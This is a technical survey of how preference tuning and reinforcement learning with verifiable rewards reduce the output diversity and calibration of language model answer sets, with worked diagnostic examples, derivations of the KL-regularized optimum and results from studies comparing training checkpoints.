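# Output diversity and the calibration of answer sets from preference-tuned language models

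## Answer sets, preference tuning and calibration: the basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Most people who ask it a question want one answer, but for some questions the useful output is an *answer set*, which is several candidate answers to the same question, such as a ranked list of diagnoses or a handful of competing explanations. *Preference tuning* trains a model on judgments of which of two answers is better, and is one of the main steps in turning a raw language model into an assistant. It produces answers that people rate highly, but it often makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, which can leave gaps in an answer set. It can also worsen *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often the model is right.

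Suppose a patient's findings fit four diagnoses, A, B, C and D, with true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Among 1,000 patients with the same findings, about 500 have A, 300 have B, 150 have C and 50 have D. A clinician who is given only A has the best single guess but will be wrong for about half of these patients. A list of A and B contains the right disease for 80% of them, and adding C raises that to 95%. A list of all four also helps the clinician decide which diseases a test should distinguish and whether D, though unlikely, is dangerous enough to rule out first.

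Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. Symptoms and history often point to several diseases until further exams exclude some, so Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) included differentials in *DDXPlus*, a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients. One of these patients is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain. Her differential has seven entries, with unstable angina first at 0.262 and her actual disease, a collapsed lung, last at 0.060. (These probabilities are rescaled scores from a commercial rule-based diagnosis system, not measured frequencies.) A longer list also helps in real cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 difficult published cases to AMIE, a language model optimized for diagnostic reasoning. The correct diagnosis was first in 29% of its lists and in the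 top ten in 59%.

### One unknown answer, or several correct ones

The patient above has one disease, and the list names several because nobody yet knows which one it is. Other questions have several correct answers at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that includes both situations. A patient has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The cause may be appendicitis or a kidney stone, and the clinician cannot tell which. To find out, the clinician may order a blood count and a urinalysis, which are both appropriate tests.

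When exactly one diagnosis is true, the probabilities of the candidates cannot add up to more than one, and the chance that a list contains the true diagnosis is the sum of the probabilities of the diagnoses on it. This limit doesn't apply to tests, because more than one can be appropriate at once. Two tests can each be appropriate with probability 0.9, for example.

Researchers sometimes score the same data both against a single correct answer and against a set of them, and the choice changes what counts as a mistake. Each patient in DDXPlus has one true disease, but the dataset also supplies a reference differential, which is a list of plausible diagnoses. Puri and colleagues treat every diagnosis in that list as correct, so a model can earn credit for naming a disease the patient does not have. This is reasonable if the aim is to list plausible diseases, but a reader who takes the score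 for diagnostic accuracy will be misled.

### Three ways to obtain a set

The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and merge the duplicates. Each draw is independent, so the answer frequencies also roughly estimate the model's probabilities. Rare answers take many draws to appear. Even if the model's probabilities matched the patient's true ones, ten draws would include D, which has a 5% probability, only about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$).

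A user can instead ask for a list in one reply, for example "give the four most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each". The model writes each entry with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. However, the user fixes the length of the list in advance, and the model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match the frequencies that repeated sampling would give. A user can also combine the two methods. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model writes a list of up to seven diagnoses on each of five separate attempts, and the scoring pools the five lists.

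The last method uses a statistical rule to set the length. Conformal prediction, the best-known family of such rules, uses a collection of questions with known answers to find a cut-off on some score, for instance the model's probability for an answer. The cut-off is chosen so that keeping every answer above it would have retained the correct one for, say, 90% of those questions. The same cut-off is then applied to new questions, so an easy case may get one diagnosis and a hard case six. The 90% holds on average over questions of the same kind and is not guaranteed for any individual patient. When the possible answers are free text, the rule also needs a set of candidates, which usually comes from sampling or from a list. With sampling, the answer set cannot include a diagnosis that the model never writes.

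### How a model comes by its answers

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

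*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same kind of training on example conversations, so that the model learns to reply to questions by imitating the examples one token at a time. If every example on a topic gives the same answer, supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers the model gives before preference tuning begins.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, works on whole answers. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake, the model can drift into text that pleases the reward model and nobody else. The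 usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized, so the reward dominates when $\beta$ is small.

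Like RLHF, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a form of preference tuning. It uses the same sort of comparisons but no separate reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the starting model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO and penalized RLHF have the same ideal solution, which is the starting distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

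*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, is not a form of preference tuning. Its reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known result. In the standard form, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes the two methods by what judges the answer, which is a learned judge of taste in preference tuning and a program in RLVR. The program can therefore pass an answer that people find ugly and fail one that they find clear and polite.

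Both kinds of reward can still narrow a model's outputs, as the example of the patient with four possible diagnoses shows. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 whenever the model names the disease that the patient turns out to have. A model that always names A receives 0.50 on average. A model that names each disease as often as it occurs receives only $0.50^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.365$, although it represents the patient's situation better. A reward model that scored A highest would also push the model towards always naming A.

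How much narrowing occurs depends on more than the type of reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every training stage. In the line of direct-answer models, RLVR after supervised fine-tuning and DPO removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics problems. RLVR applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity, on average over 15 tasks.

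Released copies of that sort are useful because modern recipes apply several training stages in sequence. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, and isolating the effect of preference tuning requires testing the versions in between as well.

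### Diversity of answers and diversity of wording

"Appendicitis", "acute appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix" are three wordings of one diagnosis. All the wordings that give the same answer form an *answer class*. *Diversity* means how many different answer classes a model produces for one question and how evenly it spreads its probability over them. A model with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 can produce four diagnoses, and so can a model that matches the patient's true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. One measure that combines number and evenness is the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of about 1.2 classes for the first model and 3.1 for the second. *Mode collapse* is concentration on one or a few classes when others are also valid. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, for a random persona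 ten thousand times, more than a tenth of the characters had the first name Astrid.

Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured the two separately on story-writing prompts. From the base model to the final reasoning model, their index of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between two outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

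To count classes, researchers must decide when two answers are the same, and their criteria differ. For open-ended text, *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other; its classifier was trained on human judgments of 1,000 pairs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly has a language model judge whether the second response gives a reader substantially new information. Le Bronnec and Yokota use a stricter method for diagnoses, mapping each one to a numbered concept in a medical vocabulary so that synonyms with the same number merge automatically.

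A poor rule for deciding whether two answers are distinct counts differences in style as differences in substance. Puri and colleagues, for example, treat two programs as distinct when their syntax trees differ. They print three programs as an example of diverse output, but the first and third both convert two numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in where they place the intermediate variables. A programmer looking for another approach would find only two in that set.

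### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.7 should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single wrong answer at 0.7 doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers at confidence 0.5, of which 22 are correct. Accuracy is 0.75 in the first group, a gap of 0.15, and 0.55 in the second, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, where zero is a perfect score.

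The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer at confidence 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it is right and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it is wrong. For the four-diagnosis patient, a model that names A with confidence 0.5 scores 0.25 whether A is right or wrong. At confidence 0.9 it scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, an average of 0.41. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score.

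The two measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose two models each answer fifty of a hundred questions correctly. One gives a confidence of 0.5 every time, while the other gives 1 for its correct answers and 0 for its wrong ones. Both have an ECE of zero, even though the first model's confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, respectively.

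A set needs its own confidence, which is the probability that it contains a correct answer. For the list "A, B", this is the sum of the two answers' probabilities, 0.80, because only one of them can be true. When several answers can be correct together, their probabilities can't just be added.

### Hit rate, set recall and set precision

Three quantities measure how good the answers in a set are. *Hit rate* is the share of questions whose set contains at least one correct answer. *Set recall* is the share of a question's correct answers that the set contains, and *set precision* is the share of the set's answers that are correct. If a question has four correct answers and a model gives three answers, two of them correct, the question counts as a hit, with a set recall of 2/4 and a set precision of 2/3.

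When each question has only one correct answer, set recall is 0 or 1 for each question, and its average equals the hit rate. When there are several correct answers, the measures can differ, and a narrow model can score very well on two of them. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained a diagnosis system called BASD twice, once to predict the patient's true disease and once to predict the whole differential. BASD is an ordinary supervised network, not a language model, so it involves no preference tuning. In the table below, the hit rate is measured against the true disease, and the other two columns are measured against the reference differential.

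| BASD's training target | Hit rate | Set recall | Set precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true disease | 98.8% | 21.9% | 99.4% |
| The whole differential | 99.3% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The version trained on single diseases almost never missed the patient's illness, and almost everything it listed was plausible, but it left out nearly four fifths of the diseases a doctor should have considered. The hit rates are very high partly because the dataset's makers discarded patients whose true disease was missing from the reference differential.

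Papers use the word "coverage" for all three quantities. In work on conformal prediction it normally means the hit rate. The hit rate also appears as "top-10 accuracy" in McDuff and colleagues' work and as "pass@k" in programming benchmarks, where a hit means that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Le Bronnec and Yokota use "coverage" for set recall in their diagnosis task and for the number of distinct valid results in molecule design, where nobody can list every correct answer. Puri and colleagues define it as the number of correct answers divided by the size of the set, which is set precision, but label it the average number correct. They report a value of 1.35 for sets of three programs, which must be a count because precision cannot exceed 1. The corresponding set precision is 0.45.

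## Theory: why preference tuning concentrates probability

The RLHF objective balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any reward function and penalty strength, there is a single optimal distribution over answers, which has an explicit formula. Some researchers use this formula to attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty, while others attribute the loss to raters' preferences. Another explanation is that training itself favours whichever answer is already most probable.

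### The optimum of the RLHF objective

Written out over the possible answers to one question, with the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the reference, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

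The terms in the lower half of the fraction don't add up to one over all answers. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term of $J$ is a constant, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and halving $\beta$ squares that factor. DPO has the same ideal solution, and so does RLVR if its developers keep the penalty.

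Lanchantin and colleagues point out that without a penalty, a model can put all its probability on one of several equally rewarded answers and still be optimal. The penalty rules this out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model allows keeps a probability above zero. Those probabilities do stay above zero at the optimum, but this doesn't help much with answer sets, because a user who draws ten samples will almost never see an answer with a probability of one in a million.

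### When raters disagree

Suppose raters are divided over two answers, $y$ and $y'$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated what the optimum does with such a disagreement. Their result applies to RLHF and DPO. Both usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers $y$ equal the reward gap $r(y) - r(y')$. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the gap is therefore $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum becomes

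$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Tuning thus raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and 60% of raters prefer $y$, the tuned model's odds of giving $y$ at $\beta = 0.1$ are $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, or a probability of about 98%. At $\beta = 1$ the probability would be 60%, matching the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the tuned probability of $y$ for other splits, with the same reference model.

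| Raters who prefer $y$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

This matters for answer sets because the minority answer is sometimes the useful one. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. In five attempts, a model that matched the 60/40 split would have a 92% chance of trying coordinates at least once. At the tuned model's odds of 58 to 1 against coordinates, the chance would be about 8%.

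Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made a related argument earlier in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and called the extreme case "preference collapse". They stress that even a perfect reward model would not remove the bias, because the penalty carries the reference model's own biases into the tuned model. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer $y$, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. The tuned model gives $y$ 14% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 87% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. When the reference model gives some answers more often than others, no fixed $\beta$ reproduces the raters' split for every question.

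Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that the penalty combines two quantities:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its answers more widely, and the other term is larger when the model gives answers that are likely under the reference model. A single $\beta$ multiplies both, so a developer who wants more spread must also keep the model closer to the untuned one. The proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight.

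Amplifying the majority preference can be useful. Raters disagreed in 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and they note that much of this may be random error. If raters prefer the worse answer only through inattention, a model that strongly favors the majority's choice will choose better than any individual rater. If raters find both answers acceptable, amplification discards one of them for no reason. The comparisons alone don't distinguish these cases, since both produce split votes.

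### Raters who prefer familiar text

Even raters who agree with one another can cause narrowing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, therefore propose that raters favour conventional answers over equally good unusual ones, which they call *typicality bias*. They use a base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity and write the reward as

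$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the familiarity term into an extra power of the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the power $\gamma$ greater than one. Among answers of equal merit, the tuned model is then a *sharpened* copy of the reference. It raises each reference probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the most likely answers. A lower $\beta$ strengthens this effect.

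To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, so any difference in helpfulness had to come from something other than rated correctness. They then measured each answer's per-token likelihood under two large base models. The estimated $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with Llama 3.1 405B and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are positive, which means that raters tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful.

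This is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that it is a bias, because predictable text may also be clearer or better organized even when correctness ratings are equal. The estimate also doesn't translate directly into a power, because it concerns average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the power for an answer of $n$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 2.9 for a three-token diagnosis and only 1.03 for a 200-token explanation. The formula also treats the base model as the reference, but the reference in RLHF is usually a supervised fine-tuned model.

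The argument is specific to preference tuning. In RLVR, a program that checks a final number against the known answer gives no extra reward for familiar wording.

### Sharpening the four diagnoses

The patient in the earlier example has four possible diagnoses, with true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose the starting model's probabilities match these, the four answers have equal true rewards, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027, 0.003375 and 0.000125. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1555, gives the tuned model's probabilities.

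| Diagnosis | Probability before | Probability after | Chance of appearing in five samples, before | Chance of appearing in five samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.969 | over 0.999 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.832 | 0.615 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.556 | 0.104 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.004 |

The chance that a diagnosis with probability $q$ appears at least once in five samples is $1 - (1-q)^5$. Adding these chances gives the average number of distinct diagnoses, which tuning reduces from 2.58 to 1.72. Weighting each chance by the true probability of the disease before adding gives the hit rate, which falls from 0.83 to 0.70. Tuning affects the unlikely diagnoses most, and the number of samples needed for an even chance of seeing D at least once rises from 14 to about 860.

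Tuning also worsens calibration. The tuned model gives A a probability of 0.80 when the true figure is 0.50, so its distribution implies a hit rate of 0.91. At that rate, the five samples would contain the right disease for 91 of 100 such patients, but they actually contain it for only 70. Before tuning, the implied and actual hit rates were both 0.83.

Sharpening does not change the order of the diagnoses. The three most likely are still A, B and C, and a list of them contains the right disease 95% of the time. Sharpening therefore harms repeated sampling much more than it harms a list that follows the model's ranking. But the tuned probabilities of A, B and C add up to more than 0.999, which overstates how often the list contains the right disease.

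The order can change if the true rewards differ. In this example, with $\beta = 0.1$, D overtakes C once its true reward exceeds C's by more than $\gamma\beta \log(0.15/0.05) \approx 0.33$. That might happen if raters gave credit for mentioning a rare but dangerous disease. The top three would then be A, B and D, with a hit rate of 85%.

Wording can also change the order of the diagnoses, because the formula applies to complete texts and not to answer classes. Suppose the model spreads A's probability of 0.50 evenly over five phrasings, while each of the other diagnoses has only one. Each phrasing of A then has a probability of 0.10, which cubing shrinks by a much larger factor than B's 0.30. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.76 and A only 0.14. The diagnosis the model gives most often is now wrong for 70% of such patients, although the raters had no preference between the diseases.

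### Tied and unequal rewards

The most general form of the argument comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They compare any two answers at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference, a small difference in reward produces a huge difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues take $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common, and a reward gap of 0.1. The higher-reward answer is then $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely. Learned reward models give finely graded scores, so this part of the argument applies readily to preference tuning.

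In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The second term is then zero for any two correct answers, so they keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If a base model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, ideal RLVR preserves that imbalance. Typicality bias changes the ratio because it gives unequal rewards to answers of equal merit.

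The formula also gives the value of $\beta$ at which the most likely answer changes. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum when the one less likely under the reference model has a reward higher by $\beta$ times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, the switch should occur at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the most likely answer did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

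Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) is a proposed correction that gives good answers that are rare under the reference model just enough extra reward to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. This is the right target when a question has several correct answers. It would be a poor target for the patient with one unknown disease if all four diagnoses counted as good. Each diagnosis would get a probability of 0.25. Five samples would then be more diverse than the untuned model's, with 3.05 distinct diagnoses on average, but their hit rate would be lower, at 0.76 instead of 0.83.

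### An advantage that grows during training

GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments show more narrowing than the formula for tied rewards can explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two probabilities. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, over a range of values of $\beta$, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was already more likely under the base model. The others settled on 2, reversing the order of the two probabilities, which the formula never does when rewards are tied.

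Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training instead of its end point. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return $\sum_i p_i r_i$, in which the model's own probability $p_i$ multiplies the reward of each outcome. A frequent outcome therefore has more influence on the updates. In an idealized model with one adjustable score per outcome, they show that

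$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more frequent one pulls further ahead, which increases its influence on the next update.

For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The reward from a checker is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Solving the equation shows that when errors have fallen to 1%, A has a probability of 82% and B 17%. A has gone from one and a half times as likely as B to almost five times as likely, although both always earned the same reward.

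Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call this collapse inevitable even with a KL penalty. Their equation describes the effect of the reward alone. A penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the full objective then has the optimum derived above, where tied answers keep their ratio. Advantages also shrink as errors disappear. If every outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the average update would change nothing, although chance differences between samples could still shift probability between answers. The argument is most convincing when the penalty is weak and the model still makes mistakes.

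One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. If the model used every path equally often, it would reach the first destination 83% of the time. The trained model found both early on but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. A diagnosis that a language model can express in many ways might gain a similar advantage, though the experiment did not test this.

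Their correction, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the multiplier. Training then converges when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example of the patient with four possible diagnoses, if a checker rewards the model for naming the disease the patient turns out to have, the average rewards are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. These equal the true probabilities, so the model learns to name each disease with its true probability, whereas plain reward maximization would end with the model always naming A.

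Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions each have several valid hypotheses, all of them known. Their baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same question. In these RLVR experiments, set recall rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. The correction estimates probabilities by counting outcomes within each sampled group, so the estimates are crude when groups are small. With groups of four, set recall on causal graphs reached only 18%.

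The correction doesn't transfer easily to preference tuning. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged. But it changes probabilities that are proportional to reward. Rewards of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 25% and 75%, while rewards of 11 and 13 give 46% and 54%. A developer would have to choose a zero point for the rewards, because the preference data don't determine one. The correction also doesn't work directly with algorithms that learn a separate estimate of future reward, such as PPO, which Xiao and colleagues used for RLHF.

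### How closely real training follows the theory

The derivation of the optimum assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens in RLVR when it can't. The ideal result would be the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones preserved. If the network can't produce that distribution, a very small $\beta$ can push training towards one it can produce, with nearly all the probability on one or a few correct answers. A weak penalty could then destroy diversity even though the rewards are tied and, according to the formula, $\beta$ should not matter. The prediction is qualitative, and the paper gives no threshold for $\beta$.

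Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO, which draws new answers from the model as it trains, reduced diversity more than offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs. They explain that as the model's answers become more alike, so do the examples it learns from next. Every valid answer in their persona task had the same reward, so this narrowing did not require raters to prefer one persona over another.

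Most training runs also stop before the optimum, which limits the damage. Xiao and colleagues consider early stopping only a partial remedy, because training still moves toward the same biased target. How far a run gets can vary widely. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model, so this was preference tuning, not RLVR. With two standard algorithms, the average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6, but the average number of distinct answers to creative prompts hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88 (standard errors about 0.25). The chat model may already have lost much of its diversity in earlier training, which this comparison can't detect because it starts from the chat model.

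## Comparisons before and after tuning: how much diversity is lost

The theory predicts that tuning will narrow a model's answers but not by how much, because most training runs stop short of the optimum. To measure how much diversity is lost, researchers compare *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved before and after each training stage. They give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample several outputs for each prompt, and compare how much the outputs vary. If two checkpoints differ only by a round of DPO, the change in diversity is the effect of that round on that model.

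Every checkpoint needs the same *temperature* setting, because a low temperature sharpens each next-word distribution before the model draws from it, which makes outputs more alike without any training. The prompt format is harder to hold constant, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares four checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, gives the base model plain text and the tuned models a chat format. Part of the drop in diversity between a base model and its first tuned checkpoint may therefore only reflect that the model has learned to answer the question.

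### What the measures miss

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or word pieces. The *distinct n-grams* measure counts the different n-grams in a set of outputs. A corrected version compares this count with the number expected by chance, so that short outputs have no advantage. Both versions measure only wording, so two phrasings of the same diagnosis count as diverse.

*Embedding similarity* is meant to capture meaning. A network turns each output into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between outputs. This measure can err in the opposite direction and understate diversity, since two long explanations that differ only in the name of the disease may look nearly identical. Style also affects it. In a pilot test for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), the model ernie-4.5 appeared to be the clearest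 outlier in content because of its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh made every model answer in one word, ernie-4.5 gave no answer that was unique to it.

A third approach uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of outputs contradict or imply each other, and counts contradictions as diversity. These contradictions may come from a model that represents several positions or from one that is incoherent.

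Counting answer classes avoids these problems when answers are short enough to match exactly. Parikh asks for one word in each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and treats each word as a class. The method doesn't measure variety in reasoning or style, and it would need a rule for synonyms to handle diagnoses.

### Which training stage narrows the outputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported an early controlled comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike in wording and embedding, but a measure of contradiction between summaries showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no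 meaningful difference, though the outputs were longer and the measures less suitable. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced diversity further, although the formula for the optimum suggests that the penalty should preserve diversity.

Kirk and colleagues began with the fine-tuned model, so their comparison doesn't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues started from the base model. They ran 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value, with 16 outputs per prompt. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Only the DPO stage is preference tuning.

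| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct-answer | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both lines lost about two thirds of their diversity, but at different stages. Nearly all of the reasoning line's loss happened in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. The direct-answer line learned from a broader mixture of sources and kept more diversity until DPO, which removed over a third of what was left. Preference tuning can therefore cause a large loss or almost none, depending on how varied the model's outputs still are when preference tuning begins.

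The temperature was 0.6 throughout, so the losses might differ at a temperature of 1. Prompting doesn't seem to undo the losses. When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning models answer without first writing out their reasoning, the answers were less accurate on hard tasks but no more varied.

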